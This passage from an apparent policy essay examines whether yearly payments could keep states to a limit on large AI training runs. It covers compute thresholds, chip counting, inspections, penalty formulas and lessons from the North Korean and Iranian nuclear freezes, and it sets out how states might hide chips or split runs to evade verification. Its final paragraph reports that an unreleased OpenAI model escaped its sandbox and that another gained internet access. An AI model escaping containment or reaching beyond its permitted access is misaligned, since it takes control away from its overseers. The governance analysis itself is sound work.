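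The exact protection depends on contracts that sponsors cannot sign until the investment fund legally exists. If the contracts let a sponsor withdraw early, the fund might have to sell bonds in a bad market to repay it, and private lenders would have a smaller cushion against losses. Lenders and credit rating agencies therefore have good reason to insist on long commitments that are hard to leave early.

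A sponsor guarantees only its capital, even if it can't withdraw. If the fund earns too little to pay $4 a hectare, no sponsor has to make up the difference, and a forest country that met its obligations has no right to demand it.

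## What an AI agreement would count if it paid for restraint

The facility would pay governments for leaving their forests standing. Some researchers want governments to similarly refrain from training the most capable AI models. If states agreed on a limit, they could in principle set up restraint payments, meaning yearly sums for states that keep to it.

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers measure the computation (compute) used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The drafters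 work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China put off superintelligence until 2040. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

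Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but doesn't give the state a reason to keep accepting the agreement as its leaders and relative power change. A yearly payment might provide one.

### What existing proposals offer

Most proposals would share the benefits of AI with states as a reward for joining an agreement. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three things that leading states could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. It suggests offering these benefits only to states that take part in safety agreements.

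They come closest to a restraint payment when they discuss races between states. A leading state could promise part of its AI profits to a state that is behind. If the promise is credible, the trailing state might gain more by cutting its own AI investment and taking its share than by entering a race it could easily lose. The proposal doesn't include a yearly rate, a way to measure the cut or a penalty for breaking the deal.

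Dennis and colleagues also discuss where the money might come from. For example, a group of governments could buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. This resembles the forest investment fund, but it would be an awkward way to pay for restraint because a limit on training might reduce the companies' profits, and the fund would then earn less when states kept to the agreement. The forest fund avoids this problem because its income comes from bonds, not logging.

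*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, likewise describes sharing technology and resources as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that the consortium's members share the benefits of a joint research project. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, the speaker describes civilian nuclear power as compensation for countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

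Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would put economic sanctions on reluctant states if necessary. MIRI argues elsewhere that a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter countries that stayed outside. On this view, the coalition wouldn't need to pay most of those countries.

Stafford and Trager's draft paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) presents a mathematical model of a race between a leading state and a lagging one. In one version, the leader pays the laggard not to do AI research. The deal lasts under some conditions. Under others it fails, because the leader has less to fear from a race as it gets further ahead, so it will pay less and may eventually pay nothing. The laggard foresees this and would start racing while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so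 it never starts paying.

In their analysis, a single large payment also fails unless someone can enforce the contract, because the laggard can take the money and resume its research. Sharing technology sometimes works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to the leader to threaten a race.

In Stafford and Trager's model, research is a yes-or-no choice, and both sides know what counts as a unit of it. They don't study how governments would measure research progress in practice. No published proposal appears to include regular payments for a measured amount of restraint, so the payment rates and formulas that follow are a thought experiment.

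### Why a baseline works badly here

A scheme like REDD+ would pay a state for using less compute than it would have used without the payment. Such a baseline is hard to estimate even for forests, where past clearing gives some idea of what to expect. It would be harder to estimate for compute, because compute use can grow so quickly that past use is a poor guide to future use.

Suppose a state's training compute doubles every year for five years and reaches 100 units. The state then joins an agreement and keeps its use at 100. The table shows what reduction it could claim under different baselines.

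| Baseline | Claimed reduction after one year | Claimed reduction after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five years before joining (about 39 units) | None | None |
| Use in the year before joining (100 units) | None | None |
| Use keeps doubling each year | 100 units | 700 units |
| Use triples each year | 200 units | 2,600 units |

Under the first baseline, a state that stopped a doubling trend would seem to have done worse than expected. Under the last baseline, the same behaviour would earn it almost four times as much by the third year as under a forecast of doubling. A government could also easily raise a forecast, for example by announcing plans for a huge data centre.

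Nobody can observe a training run that never started. A state might train no large models for a year because it kept its promise, or because it lacked the chips, engineers or interest. It might also have paused without being paid. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how severe the dangers must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. A fund could not tell whether its money had changed a decision without knowing how dangerous the government privately thought the technology was.

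A stock payment avoids these estimates because inspectors can examine what a state has now. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says it is possible, or soon will be, to verify how much compute an operator has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training or running models.

Finding one hidden run is enough to show that a state has cheated, but no number of clean inspections can prove that it hasn't. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims". Satellites can photograph an entire forest, including the parts a government would like to hide, but inspectors checking an AI agreement can examine only the chips they know about.

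### Counting chips

An agreement could pay a state for each AI chip it registers and keeps from prohibited training. Inspectors could begin counting almost immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes visits in which international inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Later, it might be possible to verify the chips' location remotely.

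The location of a chip doesn't reveal its use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check what chips are doing. Security features inside chips could log their activity, devices on the network could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could record measurements such as power use. States could also protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies.

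Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain.

A chip count mainly misses undeclared chips. In a summary of a podcast about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare. If the total were equivalent to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips, the remaining 1% would be equivalent to 100,000.

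A forbidden training run would need far fewer chips. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical peak, a thousand of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Sixteen would take about five years, which helps explain why Scher and colleagues would ban any larger group of H100s outside monitored sites.

Supporters of Plan A reply that a covert project with smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects. That is plausible while the open projects are advancing, but during a full pause a covert project would only have to overtake models that had stopped improving. So Scher and colleagues seem right that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They would search for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and intelligence.

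A payment per chip would help a little with this search, because owners would earn more by declaring their chips. An honest company might register its chips for the money. But at $1,000 per chip a year, a government that hid 1,000 chips for a secret training run would give up only $1 million a year, a loss it would hardly notice.

### Counting months without a forbidden run

A payment for each month without a run above the limit would be closer to the agreement's goal. Inspectors can't observe such a month directly, so they have to account for what every known chip was doing and infer that none took part in a forbidden run.

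Suppose an operator says it used its 5,000 chips in March to answer customers' questions. Inspectors could rerun a sample of that work on computers they trust and see whether the results match. They could also estimate the total computing from power readings and compare it with the operator's records. A large gap would suggest some work was missing from the records. Interviews might also help, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict.

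These checks could still miss a run on hidden chips, or a large run that a developer split into smaller ones and reported as separate projects. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP provide too little information about compliance to expose covert development. Inspectors would also need to know something about the code and data.

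A fixed limit would also become weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years developers could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model using 10²² FLOP. The draft treaty requires no approval or monitoring below 10²² FLOP, so a state could collect its payment every month while training models as capable as those the treaty originally banned.

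Progress might also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own. Scher and colleagues would respond by restricting AI research as well as training, and would allow the limits to change. A contract promising ten years of payments would therefore need to let the limit fall, and states would have to give up more for the same money each time it fell.

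### Counting open data centres

The fund could instead pay states to let inspectors into their data centres. Access is easier to observe than restraint because it requires the state to act. Inspectors know whether they got in, whether their cameras still work and whether the operator answered their questions. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, even if nobody found a forbidden run.

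*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that a state can use alone from those that need access to another state's territory or an agreement about hardware. A state might find a large data centre with its own satellites but would usually need access to learn what is happening inside. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments share the locations of their major data centres as a first step towards such access.

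Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of Plan A's initial verification hardware at less than $10 billion and say it might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $1 million to $10 million for a $1 billion site. A fund could cover this modest cost without estimating what the site's owner would otherwise have trained. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two countries, finds that their gains from mutual restraint could pay for verification, though each would still have an incentive to advance in secret.

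But counting open data centres would not measure restraint, because a state could open 20 sites to inspectors and train a forbidden model at a twenty-first. If the fund paid for each site, the state could also divide one large site into ten small ones. Inspectors might steal models or code, so even a government that obeyed the rules could have good reasons to limit their access. Access therefore seems more useful as a condition for receiving money than as the thing the fund counts.

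### The forest formula applied to chips

The facility deducts payment for 100 or 200 hectares for each hectare cleared. A similar formula for chips might be:

*P* = *r* × (*C* − 100 × *M*)

*P* is the yearly payment, *r* is the rate per chip, *C* is the number of registered chips, and *M* is the number that the state used for forbidden training. At a rate of $1,000, a state with a million H100s would receive $1 billion a year if it kept to the agreement. The table shows its payment if inspectors discovered a forbidden run, assuming the same chip speed as before.

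| Chips used | Length of run | Compute used | Payment left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One month | 10²⁴ FLOP | $900 million |
| 1,000 | One year | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $900 million |
| 9,000 | One year | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $100 million |
| 10,000 | One year | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $0 |

In the third row, the state trains a model with more than 100 times the permitted compute and still receives $100 million. The fund could fix part of this by basing deductions on compute used instead of chips. A state would then lose more for running its chips for a year than for a month, but it could still carry out a forbidden run by accepting a known deduction.

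Proportional deductions suit forests better than AI chips because forest damage adds up hectare by hectare. A country that clears 0.1% of its forest still has the other 99.9%. But if a state can train the model that the agreement was meant to prevent with 0.1% of its chips, it hardly matters that it used the rest as agreed.

A training run could exceed the treaty's limit without causing a disaster. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public when Scher and colleagues wrote, took about four times the compute their treaty would allow. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. A run slightly over the limit might do little harm, which is an argument for a smaller penalty. But developers don't know in advance exactly what a run will produce, so a penalty based on the run's size could be far too small.

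The forest formula also fails for AI in the year after a violation. A cleared hectare no longer earns its $4 a year, so the country keeps losing a little money. A forbidden training run leaves the chips undamaged, so a state that then stopped training would get its full $1 billion the next year and still have the model.

### Why a payment per chip rewards stockpiling

Nobody can make old-growth forest in a year, so the facility's payment can't lead a country to produce a sudden surplus. But anyone with enough money and a willing seller can buy more chips. Scher and colleagues priced 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, while Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives a price of $40,000.

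At $1,000 a year per chip, the payments would take 31 to 40 years to cover a chip's price, far longer than its useful life. No government would buy chips just to collect the payments, though they would slightly subsidise chips it already wanted. At $10,000 a year, the payments would cover the price in about three or four years. If the fund kept paying after that, a state could profit by buying chips and storing them unused.

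A low rate would discourage stockpiling, but it would also limit the penalty, because a state can lose no more than its whole payment. A state with a million chips would risk $1 billion at $1,000 a chip, but only $100 million at $100 a chip. Raising the multiplier would make the payment reach zero sooner without putting more money at risk.

Stockpiles would also make the agreement easier to break. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with many chips could abandon a deal and quickly start a large training run, leaving others little time to respond. If states dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but a high payment per chip would encourage states to keep both.

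### A fixed date, a flat sum and full forfeiture

The fund could discourage stockpiling by paying only for chips that a state owned on a fixed date. It would have to announce the date after it had passed. If the fund paid $1,000 a chip each year and gave governments six months' notice, a state that bought 200,000 chips before the date would earn an extra $200 million a year.

Even a past date would work for only a few years. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so the fund would have to decide whether replacements count. If a state could swap each old chip for one three times as fast, it would triple its computing capacity without registering any more chips. The fund could instead base payments on the computing capacity each state had on the fixed date, but most of the money would still go to the states that had built the most by then. A country that had never bought AI chips would get nothing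 for continuing to do without them. Payments would again depend on past behaviour, which the forest facility was designed to avoid.

A flat sum for each state would completely remove the incentive to buy chips. But suppose 100 states each received $100 million a year and only five of them could train a model above the limit. The fund would spend $10 billion a year, or $2 billion for each state able to exceed the limit. The other 95 would be paid not to do something they couldn't do anyway, like countries paid to preserve forest too remote to clear.

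If the fund paid only the five capable states, others would have a reason to become capable. In some cases in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader will make a deal only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. A government that wanted to be paid might therefore start an ambitious national AI programme, or at least pretend to.

A small flat sum makes more sense as payment for help with enforcement. A country with no prospect of training a leading model may still host a foreign company's data centre or lie on a smuggling route. The fund would get useful help from that country if it opened its data centres to inspectors and checked chip shipments.

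Full forfeiture would address the weakness of proportional deductions, because any confirmed run above the limit would cost a state its whole payment for the year. In the earlier example, the state would lose $1 billion instead of $100 million for a month-long run on 1,000 chips. If the payment were a flat sum, though, it would lose only $100 million. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that leading developers may spend up to $1 billion on compute for a single training run by 2027. A government willing to spend that much on a model probably wouldn't give it up to avoid losing another $100 million.

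A state could also gain much more from breaking the agreement than it spent on the run. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that states would expect unrestricted AI to produce a substantial, lasting increase in economic growth. One extra percentage point of growth in a $1 trillion economy is worth $10 billion in the first year alone. If inspectors had a 50% chance of discovering a run, the expected loss from a $100 million penalty would be $50 million.

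Full forfeiture also makes mistakes expensive. If inspectors had a 1% chance each year of wrongly concluding that an innocent state had cheated, that state would have an 18% chance of losing at least one payment over 20 years. The fund's board might hesitate to impose the penalty when the evidence was uncertain, especially on a powerful state. And once a state had lost its payment for the year, the fund could no longer use that payment to discourage a second run. The fund could withhold several years' payments instead, but then a wrongful accusation would cost the state even more.

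Smaller penalties for minor failures, such as a late report or a broken camera, would reduce these problems. But if blocking an inspection cost 5% of the payment and a forbidden run cost all of it, a state that had carried out a forbidden run would block the inspection and lose only 5%. The penalty for refusing access would therefore have to rise quickly to the full payment.

The most workable arrangement is probably to pay a flat sum to each state that registers all its chips and keeps its data centres open to inspectors. A state would lose the whole sum if it carried out a forbidden training run or refused to admit inspectors for a prolonged period. This arrangement would keep the facility's yearly check and need no baseline, but it would no longer pay by quantity. It would be better at rewarding cooperation with inspectors than at stopping a government determined to build a powerful model.

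The fund would still need a rule for readmitting a state that had trained a forbidden model. A forest country can return to the facility once it has reduced its clearing, but a promise to delete a model is hard to verify because the state could keep a hidden copy. If the fund readmitted the state, it might be paying for restraint while the state continued to use the model, but if it excluded the state permanently, it could no longer use payments to discourage another training run.

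## Whether regular payments could keep an AI freeze in place

Nobody has yet paid a state to limit its AI training, but governments have tried something similar with nuclear programmes. North Korea received regular shipments of fuel oil from 1995 to 2002 while it kept its plutonium reactors frozen. From 2014, Iran recovered some of its own frozen money in instalments while it limited its uranium enrichment.

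### Oil for North Korea's frozen reactors

In 1994 North Korea had one small working reactor, which could produce about 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, and was building two larger ones. These could have produced another 200 kilograms a year, enough for about 50 bombs. That October, North Korea signed the Agreed Framework with the United States and promised to freeze all three reactors and eventually dismantle them. The freeze also covered a partly built plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel, according to KEDO, the consortium that supplied oil to North Korea for the United States and its partners.

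North Korea had one month to complete the freeze and had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitor it throughout, according to the text published by NTI (2021), an American nuclear security organisation. In return, the United States promised two modern reactors by 2003 and heavy fuel oil until the first was finished. The oil would total 150,000 tonnes by October 1995 and 500,000 tonnes a year after that, NTI reports.

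Atomic Archive's text of the *Agreed Framework* describes the oil as making up for the energy North Korea lost by shutting its reactors. But the reactors reportedly weren't connected to a power grid, so the United States was mainly paying North Korea not to make plutonium.

In 1998 GAO, the US Congress's auditor, reported that the IAEA was monitoring the frozen sites, inspecting some others and planning to check how much nuclear material North Korea had declared in 1992. KEDO also tracked the oil, but GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that this tracking could not give complete assurance, and that North Korea had used perhaps 5% of the oil, or 75,000 tonnes, for unauthorized purposes. Those figures imply that about 1.5 million tonnes had been delivered by then.

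Congress had to approve the American share of the money. An earlier audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, put US funding for the deal at about $82 million by April 1997. Critics thought even this modest sum was too much. At a 1999 hearing, reproduced in HRNK's *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II* (2021), the opening speaker complained that North Korea had become the largest recipient of American aid in East Asia, with $645 million since 1995, including food.

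The deal collapsed in late 2002. American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing a second route to a bomb, using enriched uranium, and KEDO stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted its small reactor. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Critics blame North Korea's cheating. According to an encyclopaedia article on the *Agreed Framework*, Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal at the State Department from 1995 to 2000, said American officials knew about the uranium work from 1998. Defenders of the deal answer that the United States was also failing to keep its side, because builders didn't pour the first concrete for the promised reactors until August 2002. They add that stopping the oil shipments made things worse, because the frozen plutonium programme was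 closer to producing a bomb than the uranium one.

Both sides are partly right. The small reactor stood idle for about eight years, during which it could have made roughly 56 kilograms of plutonium, and North Korea never finished the two larger ones. The oil helped stop the activity that inspectors could see but did not stop North Korea from starting other activity elsewhere.

### Iran's own money, a month at a time

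Enriching uranium raises the share of its atoms that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons typically need about 90%. By 2013 Iran was enriching some uranium to nearly 20%, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. On 24 November that year, it agreed to the *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the United States, as a first step towards a permanent settlement.

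Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, and in return it got back $4.2 billion of its oil revenue that sanctions had frozen abroad, along with a pledge of no new nuclear sanctions while the deal lasted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action*. The first $550 million was due on 1 February 2014 and the rest in instalments until July, according to Dawn's *US explains nuclear deal with Iran*.

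Inspections became much more frequent. IAEA inspectors could enter the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and review surveillance data every day, to catch a breach sooner. They visited the unfinished Arak reactor at least monthly, up from about once every three months, according to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension*. The agency reported on compliance every month, and a joint commission of the parties handled disputes.

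The deal was meant to last six months. The IAEA's *Monitoring and Verification in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014) records that the parties extended it in July 2014. They extended it again that November, when US Secretary of State John Kerry said both sides had kept their commitments. A broader agreement replaced it in 2015. President Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018 and restored sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits the following year.

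The instalments probably explain only part of Iran's restraint. Sanctions still blocked most of its roughly $100 billion in foreign reserves, and Iran could hope to recover much more than the instalments by keeping to the interim deal and reaching a permanent one. *Iran Nuclear Deal*, published by the Indian defence institute IDSA, notes that Iran had already slowed construction at Arak and added little enrichment capacity after President Rouhani took office, so some of what the six powers paid for might have happened anyway.

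### What an AI freeze would need

The Iranian deal is a reason to pay at short intervals. The forest facility would pay once a year, but a developer can complete a forbidden training run in a month. A state that lost a yearly payment for cheating would have little more to lose for the rest of the year. With monthly payments, it could start earning again as soon as it stopped. An outgoing government would also receive most of the money for its own restraint, instead of leaving it to its successor. But each monthly payment would be a twelfth as large, so the fund might have to withhold several after a serious breach.

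Monthly payments also require inspectors who can verify compliance every month. Iran let foreign inspectors into its most sensitive plants daily, but AI companies may find such access harder to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2026 to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that they have not fully done so, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. The companies invited those evaluators, and inspectors sent by a rival government would probably see less.

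Regular payments also depend on politics in the paying country. North Korea's oil depended on a US Congress in which many members disliked the deal, while Iran's instalments came from Iran's own money. An AI fund that needed new money from several parliaments every year would be fragile, particularly if some of that money went to a rival.

Secret activity was the main weakness of the North Korean deal. With Iran, the powers could draw on a parallel process. In the same month as their deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a framework for resolving past and present questions about Iran's programme, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. For AI, the equivalent of a secret uranium programme would be a hidden group of chips.

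By Wit's account, the United States kept sending oil to North Korea for about four years after it learned of the country's uranium work. Stopping the oil risked North Korea restarting its reactors, which it later did. An AI fund that caught a state in a small violation would face the same choice. It could keep paying despite the violation, or stop paying and release the state from the larger freeze.

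### How large the payment would have to be

Suppose a state receives a payment *p* every year while it keeps to a freeze. If it cheats, it makes a gain worth *G*, and there is a probability *q* that inspectors find out and the payments end for good. If the state discounts the future at a rate *r*, a permanent stream of payments is worth *p* / *r* today. Cheating does not pay if:

*p* ≥ *r* × *G* / *q*

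The table gives the smallest yearly payment that would meet this condition at a discount rate of 10%.

| Gain from cheating | 90% chance of discovery | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1.1 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 billion | $11 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $111 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

Better inspection greatly reduces the payment needed to deter cheating. If the gain from cheating is $100 billion, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 50% cuts that payment by $80 billion a year. Supporters of Plan A estimate that their first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total.

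Stock prices give a rough idea of how much a freeze would cost AI companies' shareholders. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, the largest in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The Chinese version, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, puts the company's value at the time at about $1.5 trillion. If half of that value comes from expected profits on models more capable than today's, a freeze that delayed those profits by a year would cost Anthropic's shareholders alone about $68 billion, at a 10% discount rate. That is 20 times what the forest facility expects to pay all its members in a year.

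This probably overstates the compensation companies would need for a freeze covering all of them. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown could suit AI companies because each new generation of models costs more than the last. A company also loses less by stopping when its competitors stop too. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed when Anthropic announced a six-week delay on 30 November. Its shares rose 16% that day, although the delay was short, and a broker's favourable rating and the company's entry into a major stock index may explain much of the rise.

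Chip makers would have a better claim to compensation, because fewer new models would mean fewer orders. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, disagrees with calls for a slowdown.

Governments may care more about the military value of AI than about revenue, and military value is much harder to price. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. Americans who share his view would probably not give up their country's lead over China for a yearly payment. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by over 1,000 employees of AI companies, describes companies and countries as being under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

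Restraint is therefore the most valuable thing one power could offer another. If cheating would end a rival's freeze as well as the payments, the formula becomes *p* + *B* ≥ *r* × *G* / *q*, where *B* is what the rival's restraint is worth to the state each year. Suppose cheating would bring a state $1 trillion and inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering it. The state would need benefits worth $200 billion a year to keep to the freeze. If it valued its rival's restraint at $190 billion a year, the fund would have to pay it $10 billion a year, but if it valued that restraint at $50 billion, the fund would have to pay $150 billion. Payments can make up a small shortfall for states that already want a freeze, but they are unlikely to persuade a state that expects to win the race.

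### Who would be paid, and who would build in order to be paid

The states with the strongest AI companies are the hardest to pay. American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to figures from Amodei that Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. If a fund paid China to stay behind, American taxpayers would be paying their main rival. Members of Congress objected to giving North Korea $645 million over several years, so they would be unlikely to approve $20 billion a year for China. If the United States and China each paid the other $20 billion, the payments would cancel out.

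Smaller states would be easier to pay, but paying capable states would encourage others to become capable. North Korea's deal covered reactors it had not finished. Its one working reactor had an electrical capacity of 5 megawatts, and the two under construction would have added 250. In exchange for freezing its reactors, North Korea was promised new ones with about 2,000 megawatts. Little evidence suggests that it had started the reactors in order to bargain them away, but it did learn that an unfinished programme could be worth a lot. In talks with the United States in 2000, it asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles, but the United States did not pay.

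Suppose an AI fund paid $2 billion a year to every state that could train a model above the limit, and that a convincing national programme cost $5 billion to build. A government could recover its costs in two and a half years without training anything dangerous. If ten governments did this, the fund would owe an extra $20 billion a year. Some governments might not need to finish their programmes, since half-built data centres and a few well-known researchers could be enough to start negotiations.

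The fund could refuse to pay any state that built its programme after the agreement. But a newcomer that was refused payment might then use what it had built. Controlling the supply of chips would work better, because most governments would have to buy them abroad. On 16 November 2026, the United States announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using those chips through data centres in other countries. Similar controls could make it very difficult for most states to build AI capacity for sale, but they would work much less well against a country that makes its own chips.

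### Money, AI services or chips

Fuel oil had a great advantage as a payment because North Korea burned it and needed more. KEDO and its partners supplied at least 45% of the country's heavy fuel oil, so stopping the shipments would hurt quickly, and the suppliers would not have to recover anything. Access to finished AI systems would work similarly. If a state's hospitals, banks and factories relied on a foreign model, the supplier could cut off access the day after a breach.

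Chips are more like the promised reactors, because a supplier can't easily take them back. The United States accepted that risk with North Korea partly because it considered the new reactors less useful for making weapons than the old ones. A chip supplier could similarly hold back its best chips. According to Head Topics, Trump suggested in November that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips had overtaken them. But a state can make up for slower chips by using more of them. If the older chip is a third as fast, 3,000 can do roughly the work of 1,000 newer ones, though they use more electricity and are harder to coordinate.

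Renting out computing capacity would let the supplier keep control of the chips, but the customer could train its own models on them and keep those models after the rental ended. The United States evidently worries about this, since the November rule is aimed at chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

Access to finished models is safer, but it could still help a state catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. A state that received a leading model as a reward for restraint could use it to design better training methods. The supplier could forbid this but might struggle to tell AI research from ordinary programming.

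Cash is no safer by itself, because a state can spend it on chips. $1 billion would buy 25,000 H100s at $40,000 each, so cash payments would also require controls on chip sales. Access to ordinary AI services seems the best reward for countries far behind the frontier, because they would benefit most and be least able to use the services to develop frontier AI. It would matter little to the United States or China, which have leading models of their own.

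### What remains when the payments stop

Under its freeze, North Korea kept its reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which still contained plutonium. It therefore didn't have to start over after the deal collapsed, and in 2003 it said it had extracted the plutonium. The Iranian deal did better in this respect because it also reduced some existing capabilities.

An AI freeze would leave in place trained models, chips and people who know how to use them, and methods could keep improving. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year, and a state's chip stock doubles each year. After a three-year freeze on large training runs, the state could immediately train with 216 times as much effective computing as when the freeze began (27 times from better methods and eight from more chips). Rivals would have very little time to react.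 Landholders in Ecuador also resumed clearing in the most threatened places when payments stopped, but they could not clear several years' worth of forest in one month.

Anthropic's delay is a mild example of this. The company postponed the main training of its next model but continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledges will offset part of the delay. A paid freeze could also cover research and purchases of new chips, but inspectors would find research harder to monitor than large training runs. Governments could also dismantle some chips during the freeze, much as Iran gave up some of its capabilities, so that a state that left would need time to rebuild.

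A temporary freeze could still be worth paying for if people used the time well. Amodei argues that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, provided researchers spent them making AI systems safer. The fund should judge the price of a freeze by what researchers were likely to achieve during it.

### An endowment, a yearly budget or a deposit

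A fund modeled on the forest facility would spare legislatures a yearly vote, but it would need a lot of capital. To pay $20 billion a year at the facility's planned spread of 2.7%, it would have to invest about $740 billion. If sponsors gave the money outright and the fund earned 5%, it would still need $400 billion. The record $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised would earn about $4 billion a year at 5%.

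Missing a payment in a bad year would also be more dangerous for an AI freeze than for forests. A country might clear somewhat more land that year, whereas a state could train a forbidden model and keep it permanently. The AI fund would therefore need a large reserve, perhaps $60 billion to cover three years of payments at $20 billion a year. Paying from a yearly budget would require less capital and make it easier to adapt if the technology changed. But any legislature could end the payments, as supporters of the North Korean deal had reason to fear.

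Iran's deal suggests that recipients could also fund the payments themselves. Each state in a freeze could put a large sum into a shared account and lose it if inspectors confirmed a breach. If a violation were worth $100 billion and had a 50% chance of discovery, each deposit would have to be at least $200 billion to deter it. If the account returned the deposit in instalments, as happened with Iran's frozen oil revenue, the remaining balance would soon be too small. The account could instead keep the deposit and pay out only the interest, which at 5% would be $10 billion a year.

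This would let the United States and China hold each other to a freeze without either subsidising the other, and each legislature would need to approve the money only once. The difficulty is arranging custody of the money. Sanctions had already trapped Iran's money abroad, but the United States and China would have to hand theirs over voluntarily and trust someone else to judge whether they had cheated, which neither has shown any interest in doing.

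Trade concessions would be simpler. At their 2026 summits, the two governments discussed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A cut of ten percentage points would save importers on each side about $3 billion a year, and either government could reverse it quickly. But both already want these cuts for other reasons, and if they made them depend on AI restraint, a dispute over a data centre could disrupt trade in farm goods.

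### Pauses and talks in 2026

The AI companies that paused training in 2026 did so without payment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). OpenAI paused again in September when a research model gained limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October.

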